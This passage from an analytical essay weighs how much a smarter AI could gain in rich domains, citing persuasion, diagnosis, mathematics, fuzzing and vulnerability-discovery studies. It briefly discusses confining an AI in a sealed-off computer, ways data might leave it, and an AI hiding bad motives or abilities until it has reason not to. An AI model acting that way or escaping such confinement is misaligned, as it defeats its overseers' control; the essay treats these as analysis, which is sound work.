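| Randomly chosen people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| AI limited to human speed and length | about 9.7 | 4.2 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Yet the AI's lead over them was larger than their lead over randomly chosen people, so even these debaters were not close to the limit of what can be achieved by text.

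The AI seems to have won by supplying more information, not by finding arguments that the debaters couldn't have made. It wrote 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to about 51 words and 92 seconds, it only tied with the coached debaters. Coaching let the debaters see what the AI would have said at any point in their old conversations. They then made 54 per cent more checkable claims, but their one-point improvement could be due to chance. Extra information also brought diminishing returns, since more than five times as many words produced only about two-fifths more effect.

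This is a difficulty for Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that speed rarely matters outside a few special tasks. However, they allow people to use simple automated tools, and a debater with software to draft replies might do much better. They also admit that they don't know how much to allow for minor human limitations such as impatience.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about persuading people to act against their own interests, and agreeing with a policy requires no such sacrifice. In another experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already discounted an earlier test involving a £20 donation, because people often give to charity voluntarily. The canvassers also had to persuade by text, which may not suit people who usually speak to donors.

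*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that a chat with an AI made people up to 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition than a neutral chat did. The study had no human persuaders for comparison. Giving facts about the issue is among the best ways to change opinions, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. It added 16.2 percentage points, while a combination of all the strategies added 23.7. The strategies came from existing research, and the choice between them made only a modest difference. The chats worked mainly on people who already sympathised with the cause. None of these experiments tests whether an AI could talk people into seriously harming themselves or their finances.

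### Diagnosis and the choice of experiments

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, in *Science*. The system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 per cent of the time and physicians with reference materials were right 36 per cent. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and the physicians 47 per cent.

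These physicians therefore had at least 47 percentage points of headroom on the hard cases. But researchers could mark the answers only because doctors had already worked out what was wrong with the patients. The comparison shows how far one generalist falls short of specialists and colleagues working together, and closing that gap is a smaller achievement than surpassing medicine as a whole. Most of the gain probably comes from remembering rare diseases and checking possibilities thoroughly. Real patients are also harder to examine than simulated ones, which answer every question in clear text.

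*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of better thinking. In this study, 24 human experts and Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, worked on eight open-ended AI research tasks. They designed experiments and drew conclusions, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone. Compared with the best human attempt on each task, Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power, so it could get as far as the best expert with about 43 per cent as much.

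Because the coding agent was the same, faster programming can't explain the lead. Thoroughness might, since a model can consider more possible experiments before choosing one. Whether or not it does, the lead is a return to thinking, and there is no sign that such returns stop at the human level. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, the models would have passed the best human attempts less than four months before reaching 2.3 times the efficiency of those attempts.

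### Mathematics

Mathematics has the clearest cases of AI finding something that people hadn't foreseen. One case concerns how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A ten-by-ten square grid with neighbours one unit apart gives 180 such pairs. In 1946 Paul Erdős showed that a carefully chosen spacing does better on large grids, and he conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better. Mathematicians proved in 1984 that the number of pairs can't grow faster than n^(4/3), which left a wide gap between the best known arrangement and the proven limit.

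In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. So for 80 years the best known arrangements fell well short of the optimum, although an expert had conjectured that they were close to it.

The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns maps that use polynomial formulas to move every point of a space. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches volume near each point. The conjecture says that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, other polynomial formulas can undo the map. By July 2026 the AI model Fable had helped to find a counterexample in three dimensions. We can check a counterexample by calculating the determinant and confirming that the map sends two different points to the same place, so no formula can send them both back.

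The mathematician Terence Tao notes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that brute force was highly unlikely to find it. This case therefore differs from the gains in persuasion and diagnosis. Checking more possibilities at random would hardly have helped, so the search must have been well directed. Yet experts could recognise the answer as soon as they saw it, as they could with the algorithm that refuted the 3SUM hypothesis, so the counterexample was unforeseen but not strongly uncontainable.

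Sotala suggested in 2017 that learning systems might develop superhuman mathematical intuition if they could study enough worked proofs. Mathematics suits these systems because a computer can check many attempts quickly. A political forecaster may wait months to learn whether a single forecast was right, so superhuman intuition about politics, if it is possible, could be much harder for an AI to develop.

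## The charge that the argument cannot be tested

Many replies to proposed limits involve changing the problem. No electric heater can be more than 100 per cent efficient, but a heat pump warms the same room with less electricity. Nobody can predict a dozen bounces of a pinball, but professional players catch the ball before it bounces that many times. In these cases we can name the way round the limit. A proponent can also say, without naming one, that a smarter agent will find a way we cannot imagine, but that reply applies equally well to every limit, including the real ones.

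Scott Alexander gives a version of the argument in *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*. A chimpanzee in a tree might feel safe from humans because it could never predict ladders, chainsaws or helicopters, and anyone who doubts what a superintelligence could do may be in the same position. But this comparison can be used to dismiss any doubt. If an AI fails, a defender can say it wasn't smart enough. If it succeeds by familiar means, the defender can say a smarter one would have done something stranger. If someone proves a limit, the defender can say the agent will get round it. Used this way, the claim is compatible with any observation, so it cannot be tested.

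If no observation could count against the argument, none could support it either. An observation supports a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when the claim is false, so failing to observe it must count against the claim, at least slightly. Proponents do cite observations, such as the evolved circuit that acted as a radio, which is mentioned in the notes on the AI Alignment Forum page about rich domains. Anyone who counts that circuit in favour of the argument has to accept that decades of automated searches with no surprises would have counted against it.

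### Newton and the iPhone

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, made the best-known version of the objection in *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (MIT Technology Review, 2017). He imagines bringing Isaac Newton from the late seventeenth century to the chapel of Trinity College, Cambridge, and handing him an iPhone. It glows, plays church music, shows him his own annotated copy of the *Principia*, does arithmetic very quickly and lets him talk to people anywhere in the world. Newton couldn't explain it. Because he knew nothing about electricity, he wouldn't realise that it needs recharging and might suppose that it would work for ever, as a prism does. He might also suppose that a device that can make light without fire can turn lead into gold.

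Someone who doesn't understand a device can't tell what it can do from what it can't. Brooks thinks we are all in this position with technology far enough beyond our own, and that "anything one says about it is no longer falsifiable". When he debates whether to fear artificial general intelligence, people tell him that he doesn't understand how powerful it will be. He replies that this is not an argument, and that everything in the universe has limits.

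He is right on both counts. But although Newton couldn't deduce the phone's limits in advance, he could discover some of them by testing it for a day or two. If he left it on, the battery would run out, and if he put it next to some lead, the lead would stay lead. The claims that can't be tested are about a device that nobody has yet.

The example also counts against people who are confident that something is impossible. If a traveller had only described the phone to Newton's colleagues, they would have had good reason to call the description magic, but they would have been wrong about everything except whether it could make gold. Brooks gives another such case, GPS, which the American military wanted for delivering munitions precisely. He says its present uses, which include synchronising the electricity grid and deciding which seeds to plant in which part of a field, "were unimagined at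 first".

Brooks also wrote that research on general intelligence seemed mostly stuck on problems of reasoning and common sense that were at least fifty years old. That claim now looks wrong, but his complaint about magic doesn't depend on it. In *My Dated Predictions*, Brooks (2018) held himself to the standard he sets for others by putting dates on his own forecasts about new technology.

### Motives and abilities

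In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) bring a similar charge against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. The three critics founded Mechanize, which works on automating labour. Their main target is the book's claim that AIs trained by something like present methods will have preferences very different from ours. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that once these AIs are powerful enough, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

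Barnett and his co-founders object that the book treats friendly behavior by today's AIs as almost no evidence about their motives. A colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office could be plotting to poison everyone, they point out, but nobody should believe this without specific evidence.

Most of this doesn't bear on the argument from rich domains, because whatever its goals, an agent could gain a great deal from better thinking. Abilities are also easier to test than motives. An AI with bad motives might behave well until it had a reason not to. It might also hide an ability, but it can't fake one where we can check the result, such as beating Kasparov at chess.

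Barnett and colleagues say it would be unreasonable to ask for evidence from a superintelligence that already exists. But they call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it predicts things only about future superintelligences and nothing testable about earlier systems. The same standard applies to a theory of returns to intelligence.

### Three complaints that people run together

The argument has three premises: that real domains are rich, that a smarter agent finds options in them that we did not foresee, and that some of these options are worth far more than ours. The charge that the argument cannot be tested counts against different premises depending on whether it means that no possible observation bears on the argument, that none will until a superintelligence exists, or that the argument rests on ignorance.

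The complaint that nothing could count against the argument is fair for premise 3 when the premise doesn't specify a size, a domain or a level of intelligence. One example would prove that a far better strategy exists somewhere, but no number of failed searches would disprove it. Premise 2 is easier to test, since we can list the options we expect and see whether the agent uses one that isn't on the list.

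Premise 1 can be tested for any particular domain. A domain stops being rich for us once we search out its best strategies or prove a low enough bound. Checkers stopped being rich for computers in this way. The claim about "almost all" domains is harder to test, because nobody has explained how to count domains. "Rich" also needs a clearer definition. Robin Hanson's main criticism of AI-risk discussions, which he repeats in *Vet Abstractions*, is that people accept abstract concepts without testing them on enough examples. Logical chess, for example, counts as rich under a strict reading of Yudkowsky's definition, although he says it isn't, so two people could agree on every fact about chess and still disagree about whether it supports premise 1.

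The complaint about having to wait for a superintelligence applies to premises 2 and 3 where they concern agents far more intelligent than us, but not to premise 1. One example is Arbital's estimate that each superintelligence has at least a one-in-three chance of being uncontainable. Suppose people built ten such machines and none ever used a strategy missing from its makers' lists. If the estimate were right, the machines were independent and an uncontainable one always used such a strategy eventually, the chance of this result would be less than 2 per cent. The estimate is therefore testable, but this test would require ten superintelligences.

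Weaker agents can provide some evidence sooner. Machines already outperform skilled people at chess, at persuasion by text and at some kinds of research, and we can compare weaker models with stronger ones. How much we can learn from this depends on whether abilities grow smoothly. Yudkowsky and Soares emphasize the gap between an AI too weak to kill us and one strong enough to succeed, because a plan for controlling AI has to work the first time we use it on the stronger kind. Barnett and his co-founders reply that there is a long continuum between powerless agents and all-powerful ones, with Microsoft somewhere in the middle. For returns to intelligence, the continuum seems the better starting assumption. Someone who expects high returns to appear only beyond some threshold should say where that threshold is and why it exists.

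The complaint about ignorance applies to the step from premise 2 to premise 3. Premise 1 is about what we don't know, and so is the conclusion that we cannot put a low ceiling on returns. Inferring that conclusion from premise 1 is not a fallacy, but it is a fallacy to replace "we can't show that returns are low" with "returns are high".

### Replies to the charge

A claim can be hard to test and still be true. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a coin in *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology*. One person thinks the coin is fair, and another thinks it always lands heads. A single toss has an even chance of refuting the second theory and no chance of refuting the first. But it would be silly to assume that every coin we find in the street always lands heads just because that belief is easier to refute.

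Evidence can count against the fair-coin theory, though. Ten heads in a row are 1,024 times as likely if the coin always lands heads as they are if it is fair. No single toss can refute the theory, but repeated tosses can make it less credible because it assigns a probability to each result. The phrase "it will find a way" assigns no probabilities, so results can't count against it in the same way.

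Another reply is that confident denial is equally untested. To be sure that a domain holds no unforeseen option of great value, someone must have searched it or found a bound. Denials are easier to refute than the argument, since one good find is enough, and some well-known ones have been refuted. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement of points could do substantially better than his, but AI models refuted this in May 2026. Computer scientists widely believed that no method for 3SUM could lower the exponent below 2, until AI models refuted that too in October 2026. However, we would need to count the denials that have held up before treating these as typical.

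Observation alone can't establish that no AI will ever do something experts can't understand even afterwards. People sometimes argue that none will because none has yet, but this assumes that stronger systems will resemble present ones, which may not be true. Yudkowsky's dialogue parodies this reasoning with a spokesman for a pyramid scheme, who points out that everyone who withdrew their money after two years got back 144 per cent of it and calls his promise to new investors purely empirical. But predicting future payments from past ones requires a theory, such as that the fund really earns the money.

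Alexander reports a more thoughtful case for denial, which is that the step from chimpanzee to human may have been a one-time gain, because people can imagine things they can't build. We tell stories about starships, so a superintelligence that built one would not surprise us the way a helicopter surprises a chimpanzee. This is a good point about outcomes, but it doesn't extend to strategies, because we can imagine a starship without knowing how to build one.

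### Does the claim predict anything?

The strongest reply is that the general claim does predict something, namely that as searchers improve, they should keep finding strategies that were missing from the lists people made beforehand. *Belief in Intelligence* gives a similar example, in which someone who believes in Kasparov's skill can predict that he will win without predicting his moves. A commenter on the essay compares Kasparov to a thermostat set to 20 °C, since we can predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will come on.

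To predict that a thermostat will keep a room warm, we also have to know how powerful the heater is compared with the weather, because on a cold enough night a small heater will run constantly and the room will still get colder. The commenter's evidence about Kasparov is Kasparov's track record against other masters, but a superintelligence has no track record at tasks that nobody has ever done.

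Alexander tried an informal test in May 2025 with OpenAI's o3. Journalist Kelsey Piper had reported that the model could name the exact California beach in a photograph. Alexander took five pictures, removed any hidden data, flipped them left to right and asked the model where they came from.

| Picture | o3's answer |
|---|---|
| Rocks on a mountain in Nepal | Correct, to within a stated 8 km |
| Featureless plain near the Texas–New Mexico border | Correct region, about 110 miles from the spot |
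| College room in California | Ohio, as an example of a large public university |
| Close-up of a lawn in Michigan | Pacific Northwest |
| Close-up of the Mekong, a plain brown rectangle | The Ganges, with the Mekong as fourth choice |

Alexander found the first two answers uncanny. He then learnt that, on another set of pictures, o3 had only narrowly beaten a master of GeoGuessr, a game of locating photographs, and had lost to a few other players. He thought many of those pictures were too easy to separate the best players. The model seemed to use cues that people understand, such as vegetation, rock type and the colour of the sky. He couldn't decide whether he had seen the chimpanzee's helicopter or just very good pattern-matching, and he wondered whether everything looks ordinary once it has happened.

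Hindsight is hard to avoid unless someone has written down in advance what would count as a surprise. Our sense of what is impossible is also unreliable. *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For "Magic" Is Pretty Low* accepts that no intelligence can override the laws of physics, but points out that people can already do things that look like magic. Trevor Rainbolt, for example, correctly guessed that a photograph of only blue sky came from Indonesia.

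### Why the prediction needs a rate and a value

Even a clear success would have confirmed only a weak prediction, because new strategies should keep turning up whether returns are high or low. In the model where an agent picks the best of N random strategies, doubling N gives an even chance of finding a strategy better than the previous best, whatever the distribution of values. High and low returns differ in the size of the improvement.

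Suppose an agent has examined a thousand strategies and now examines another thousand. We initially give a 90 per cent probability to an exponential distribution, where returns are low, and 10 per cent to a Pareto distribution with exponent 2, where they are high. The last column shows the probability we should give to the Pareto distribution after each result.

| Result of the second thousand | Chance if exponential | Chance if Pareto | Probability of Pareto afterwards |
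|---|---|---|---|
| A new record of any size | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| A new best at least twice as good as the old | 0.2% | 20% | 92% |
| No such doubling | 99.8% | 80% | 8% |

A new record alone is no evidence about returns. A doubling is powerful evidence of high returns, and its absence is mild evidence against them. The claim becomes testable once its defender says how often large improvements should appear and how large they should be. In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky similarly proposed that each side write down its curves for returns on investment in thinking and state which ones history has already ruled out. Most statements of the argument from rich domains don't include such a curve.

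### What ignorance does to an estimate

In Bayesian reasoning, we start with a probability for each possibility and adjust it according to how well that possibility predicted what we observed. In John Horgan's interview *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Yudkowsky says that a well-calibrated belief that something is 99 per cent likely requires both good enough starting probabilities and strong enough evidence. Moving from 10 to 99 per cent takes evidence that is about 900 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. This applies whether someone is sure that returns to intelligence are high or that they are low.

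Our failure to find a low ceiling is evidence against one, but its strength depends on how likely we were to find one if it existed. Suppose we give a domain a 50 per cent chance of having a low ceiling. If experts would have proved a low ceiling 60 per cent of the time when there was one, their failure to do so lowers that chance to about 29 per cent. If they would have succeeded only 2 per cent of the time, it lowers it only to 49.5 per cent. Nobody has the tools to prove a limit on how easily someone could talk a guard into opening a door, so the lack of a proof is very weak evidence that there is no limit.

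Ignorance should therefore mostly make our estimates wider. Suppose two analysts estimate what a much better planner would be worth to a company each year. Both think the gain is as likely to be above $2 million as below it, but one knows the business well and the other doesn't. (The logarithm of the gain follows a normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for the first analyst and 1.5 for the second.)

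| | Well-informed analyst | Poorly informed analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Middle estimate | $2 million | $2 million |
| Range with 90% probability | $0.9–4.6 million | $0.2–24 million |
| Chance of less than $1 million | 8% | 32% |
| Chance of more than $20 million | About 1 in 500,000 | 6% |
| Average gain | $2.3 million | $6.2 million |

The second analyst takes the possibility of a huge gain seriously, as Yudkowsky would want. But she also thinks a disappointing gain is about four times as likely as her colleague does, and her middle estimate is the same as his. People who say "we can't bound it, so it must be large" ignore the lower half of her wider range.

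The average does rise, because the gain has no upper limit here and can't fall below zero, since an agent that finds nothing new can fall back on what it already knows. Yudkowsky's argument is sound on this point, that uncertainty should raise our estimate of what a smarter agent gets. Which figure matters depends on the decision. An engineer who wants to confine a dangerous AI should worry about the 6 per cent, while someone who wants to know what will probably happen should say about $2 million.

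### Where physical law stops the widening

Many domains have an upper limit. Carnot's limit, for example, allows the best gas-fired power stations to become only about a third more efficient. Not knowing how engineers will improve turbines makes us less certain how much of that gain they will achieve, but we should still give almost no probability to a larger gain at the same temperatures.

Brooks and Yudkowsky agree about this and use nearly the same example. Brooks's story about Newton involves turning lead into gold, and *Strong uncontainability* says that no agent limited to ordinary chemistry could do that. A proponent who insists that the agent will find a way must mean either that it will use another method, such as a particle accelerator, or that chemists are wrong about lead. We can assess either claim, and laboratory work would probably have exposed such a basic error by now.

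The same page expresses much less certainty about confining an AI to a sealed-off computer with no rich way to communicate. It leaves open whether the highest reasonable confidence that the AI is confined is closer to 20 or 80 per cent. The laws that govern the computer's parts are about as well tested as the chemistry of lead. But a law excludes a strategy only if we can work out what it implies for the machine, which is hard when billions of parts can affect one another and the room around them.

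## How to tell a rich domain from a poor one

No agent will turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents, but we can't be nearly as sure that a sealed-off computer will stay sealed. We can ask five questions to place other domains between these two cases.

1. Can we list the options?
2. Has anyone proved a bound, and for what model of the world?
3. Do stronger searchers keep gaining, or do they level off?
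4. How often do independent searchers find the same things?
5. Can experts recognise a new strategy as good before they see it work?

Listing options and proving bounds correspond to the two conditions in Yudkowsky's definition of richness. The other questions help when we can do neither, which is most of the time.

### Lists and bounds

If we can list every option and check each one, nothing is left for a smarter agent to find. But a list may cover only the official moves. A list of the nine opening squares in tic-tac-toe, for example, leaves out bribing the opponent. A very long list can also make a domain look richer than it is. Nim can have a huge number of possible positions, but a simple rule is enough to play it perfectly.

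A bound is the best evidence that a domain is poor, because it covers strategies nobody has thought of. But we have to check what it applies to. *STADS* (Böhme 2018) mentions a hacker who stole $31 million from the cryptocurrency network Ethereum in July 2017. Researchers had formally verified that the protocol was sound, but the hacker exploited a flaw in the software that implemented it.

We also have to compare the bound with present performance. Carnot's limit on heat engines and Landauer's limit on erasing information are both well established, but only Carnot's makes its domain poor. Power stations are already fairly close to Carnot's limit, while computer chips are still very far from Landauer's.

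### The chance that the next find is new

When we can't list the options, we can use the ones we have found to estimate how much we are missing. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out a way to do this while breaking German codes in the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953. If a searcher makes n observations and f1 options turn up exactly once, the chance that the next observation is a new option is about f1/n.

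This is because each observation was equally likely to come last. The last one would have been new only if its item appeared nowhere else in the sample. That is true of f1 of the n observations, so the chance is f1/n. If 10,000 runs of a program turned up 20 items exactly once, the next run has about a 0.2 per cent chance of finding something new.

This estimate doesn't show how many items are left to discover. A 0.2 per cent chance could mean that one undiscovered item turns up once in 500 runs, or that a million undiscovered items each turn up once in 500 million runs. The estimate also doesn't measure value. The next new item could be worthless or worth more than everything found so far.

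### Counting a program's behavior like species

Böhme applied these statistics to fuzzing, which means feeding software many altered inputs to see whether it crashes. He noticed that ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from the animals they have caught. He treated each input as an animal and the path it takes through the software as its species.

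As an example, he ran a popular fuzzer called AFL for a week on a program that reads image files. To estimate the total number of paths, he used the number seen once (f1) and the number seen twice (f2):

total ≈ paths found + f1²/(2 × f2)

After 12 hours, AFL had seen 447 paths once and 70 twice, so about 1,427 were still missing.

| Time | Inputs tried | Paths found | Estimated total | Share found |
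|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 4,944 | 6,371 | 77.6% |
| 24 hours | 124.8 million | about 5,090 | about 5,200 | 97.9% |
| 1 week | 973 million | 5,392 | 5,408 | 99.7% |

The estimated chance that the next input would reveal a new path fell from about 1 in 142,000 after 12 hours to 1 in 1.3 million after 24. Someone who looked only at the time since the last discovery would have thought the opposite. At 12 hours, AFL had found nothing new for 18 minutes, although the expected wait was only about a minute and a half. At 24 hours, it had found a new path 31 seconds earlier, although the expected wait had grown to 15 minutes.

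The estimated totals were less reliable. By the end of the week, AFL had found almost 200 more paths than the 24-hour estimate of the total. Such estimates tend to be too low when many items are very rare, as many good strategies in a rich domain are likely to be.

AFL never made the image program crash. An input that caused a crash would have counted as a new species, so after 24 hours the chance that the next input would cause a crash was at most about 1 in 1.3 million. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) uses the same reasoning to bound the risk that remains when a test finds no errors. Böhme argues that testing can show the absence of bugs with a certain likelihood, in reply to the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's 1970 remark that it can show their presence but never their absence.

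This improves on "we looked and found nothing", but a low risk per input isn't necessarily a low risk overall. When Böhme wrote, Google's fuzzing service was generating about 10 trillion inputs a day for more than 50 projects. He also cautions that his statistical claims hold only for inputs that AFL can generate.

### Overlap between searchers

Ecologists can also estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking some, releasing them and counting the marked ones in a second catch. This method, called capture-recapture, works for anything that two searchers look for independently. Suppose one finds 100 flaws in a program and the other finds 80, with 40 in common. The first searcher found half of the second's flaws, so she has probably found about half of all the flaws, and about 200 exist. If they have only 4 in common, she has probably found about a twentieth, and about 2,000 exist. We estimate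 the total by multiplying the two counts and dividing by the overlap.

We could test how complete a list of options is by comparing it with a second list made independently. Suppose two teams of engineers separately write down ways to get data out of a sealed-off computer, and their lists contain 30 and 40 ideas. If 24 ideas are on both lists, about 50 exist and the teams have thought of 46 of them. If only 3 are on both, about 400 exist and the teams have thought of 67.

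The method assumes that the searchers work independently and that every item is equally easy to find. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, of which 100 are easy to find. Each of two searchers finds 80 per cent of the easy flaws and 2 per cent of the hard ones, or 98 in all. They will have about 64 in common, so the estimate is about 149 flaws, more than 800 too few. A large overlap may therefore mean only that the easy finds are running out. Searchers who look in different places make the estimate too high, because they would have few finds in common even if few flaws existed.

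In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) measured how often a second party reports a security flaw that someone has already reported. They used only serious flaws, except for the encryption library OpenSSL, where they also included medium-severity ones.

| Software | Years | Flaws | Reported again | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
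| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |

Overall, a second party also reported 12.7 per cent of the flaws. The true rate of rediscovery is probably higher, because people have little reason to report a flaw once a fix is public. OpenSSL's records also list only one group as having found Heartbleed, a famous flaw, although two groups found it within days of each other. But the searchers weren't fully independent, because when a well-known researcher finds a flaw in one part of a program, others start looking there too. Herr and colleagues also had to correct an earlier version of their paper, which had counted repeated reports from the same person or the same automatic tool.

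Figures from the security firm Bugcrowd, which they quote, suggest that more valuable flaws are less likely to be reported twice. A second person reported 16.9 per cent of the most severe flaws, compared with 28.1 per cent of those one level down. If this pattern holds generally, an estimate based on all flaws will understate how many of the most valuable ones are still hidden.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) of the RAND Corporation reported much less overlap. They obtained data on more than 200 attack programs that a private group had built between 2002 and 2016. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7 per cent of the flaws that the group was keeping secret. The figure was 0.87 per cent over 90 days and 40 per cent over the whole 14 years, so a rediscovery rate means little unless the period is given. These figures leave out flaws that other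 groups found and kept secret.

Ablon and Bogart suggest that overlap may be low because there are a great many flaws or because each one is very hard to find. It may also be low because private groups look for different flaws and use different methods. A great many flaws would make the domain rich, but a few well-hidden ones might not. Different methods could produce a low overlap in either case, so we can't tell how rich the domain is from the overlap between two dissimilar groups.

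Overlap seems to have risen since people began searching with AI. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Bagnall (2026), a developer of the free file-sharing program Samba, estimates that people now report perhaps a third of its valid security bugs more than once. Greg KH (2026), who works on the core of Linux, adds in the same discussion that different groups report the same flaw within the few days it takes to fix it. This is weak evidence that the flaws are running out, because two groups that use similar models are closer to one searcher than to two independent ones.

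### When the searcher changes

Estimates from repeated finds and from overlap share a more basic weakness. They describe what we would find if we kept searching the same way, but a smarter searcher searches differently.

Even a simple fuzzer can change enough to make a forecast wrong. Ten minutes into one test, AFL had run 70.5 per cent of the image program's code. The statistical forecast for 15 minutes was 71.7 per cent, but the actual figure was 83.3 per cent. Böhme attributes the jump to the way AFL builds on its earlier successes, so one lucky input can lead to many others.

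A searcher that understands the code can go straight to inputs that random changes would almost never produce. Mozilla describes a flaw that fuzzers missed for years. A web page can tell a table cell to stretch down to the last row. Firefox stored a number for the table's layout in a field that could hold values only up to 65,535, and a page that stretched a cell and then added more rows than that could get past the size check. A fuzzer is very unlikely to choose that setting and then add tens of thousands of rows, but someone who knows the size of the field has an obvious reason to try it. A fuzzer's estimate of the remaining risk could therefore be almost zero, and correct for that fuzzer, even though a searcher that understood the code could still find the flaw.

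The same thing happened on a larger scale when Mozilla moved to a newer Claude model and the number of fixes rose from 22 to 271. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found more flaws, which Mozilla rated as high severity, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). By then Mozilla had been searching its own code with leading models for months, though some of the 81 flaws may have been in new code.

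However, these numbers don't isolate the effect of a smarter model. Mozilla attributes its improvement mainly to more capable models and to its engineers becoming much better at steering them and filtering their results. Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026) reports security consultant Davi Ottenheimer's complaint that Mozilla published no fair comparison with other models. He gave two cheaper models a custom set of tools, and they found eight flaws in two minutes for 75 cents. Two of the eight matched flaws that Mythos had found. This shows that good tools can help a weaker model find some of the same flaws, but not how many of the other 269 the cheaper models would have found.

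A better experiment would give an old model and a new one the same tools, budget and frozen copy of a program. The old model would search until nearly all its finds were repeats. Suppose f1/n then put the chance that its next find would be new at 0.5 per cent, but 30 per cent of the new model's finds were flaws the old one had never seen. The gap between the two figures would show how much of the domain was out of the old model's reach, and would measure the return to better search, at least in number of flaws.

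If the new model found almost nothing more, that would be some evidence that the domain was becoming poor. It wouldn't be conclusive, because similar searchers can get stuck at the same level, as the lone agents did in the experiment with teams of AI agents.

### Recognising a strategy before it works

To test for strong uncontainability, we could show experts ten strategies that worked and ten that failed, without the results, and ask which ones worked. Someone guessing would get 15 or more right only about 2 per cent of the time. If experts score that well, they understand what makes the strategies good, even if they would never have thought of them.

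The failed strategies have to be convincing, or the test will be too easy. Until early 2026, maintainers of free software received many AI-written reports of flaws that looked correct but were wrong. Mozilla says such reports took little effort to produce but a lot of time and work to answer. It solved the problem by having the AI build a test case that demonstrates each flaw.

Mozilla's engineers therefore normally see a test case trigger a flaw before they judge it. To find out how many flaws they could recognise without a test case, someone would have to remove the test cases from the reports and mix in some false reports.

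Experts can also fail this test when no superior mind is involved. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never win approval, although experts chose all of them. The body is so hard to predict that even a drug's designers can't tell whether it will work. A poor score by experts is evidence of strong uncontainability only if the agent itself knew which strategies would succeed.

### Five domains compared

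| Domain | Can we list the options? | Is there a bound? | Do stronger searchers keep gaining? | Do independent searchers overlap? | Do experts recognise good options beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical chess | Moves yes, whole games no | Nobody can do better than win, and perfect play probably draws | Little from balanced openings, more in difficult positions | Strong players with programs nearly always reach a draw | Often, by working through the replies |
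| Browser code | No | Only for some parts, and only if the hardware behaves as specified | Yes, so far | 14% in Firefox before AI, probably more now | Hard without a test case |
| Weather prediction | No | About two weeks for a particular day, not proven | Yes, but each extra day needs much better measurements | Says little, because forecasters share the same data | Not from one forecast, but a method can be checked on past weather |
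| Drug design | No, chemists often put the number of possible small molecules near 10^60 | None for most diseases | Unclear, since approvals per dollar fell for decades | Companies often pursue the same targets, but they read the same research | Rarely |
| Persuasion | No | None on what people can be talked into | AI beats champion debaters, mainly by giving more information | Nobody seems to have measured it | Mostly, because the methods so far are familiar |

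The number of options is a weak guide to how much a smarter agent could gain. Apart from single moves in chess, we can't list the options in any of these domains, yet chess programs have little left to gain from a normal starting position. Weather prediction also looks fairly poor, at least for the weather on a particular day. Useful forecasts already reach about ten days, so forecasters would gain less than a week if the two-week estimate is right.

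Browser code looks rich at present, though Mozilla's claim that it can find all the defects implies that this will change. Drug design may be richer still, since there are so many molecules and no known bound for most diseases, but a smarter designer would still have to wait for trial results. I am least sure about persuasion, because nobody has measured how hard it would be to talk someone into a disastrous decision.

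### Forecasts that could fail

People who expect high returns and people who expect low ones should each be willing to name results that would count against their view. The thresholds below are suggestions, but both sides would have to agree on some figures before anyone saw the results.

| Measurement | Counts against high returns | Counts against low returns |
|---|---|---|
| Serious flaws that the best model of 2028 finds in a copy of Firefox frozen in 2026, after the best 2026 model has found nearly all it can | Fewer than 5 | More than 100 |
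| Lead of AI over coached champion debaters in 2028, when held to human speed and length | Less than 1 point | More than 4 points |
| Score of the best chess program of 2028 against Stockfish 19, from balanced openings on equal hardware | Below 52% | Above 60% |
| How far ahead forecasters can usefully predict a particular day's weather by 2031 | Less than 12 days | More than 20 days |
| Share of AI-designed drugs entering human trials in 2027–2029 that eventually win approval | About 10%, as now | Above 30% |

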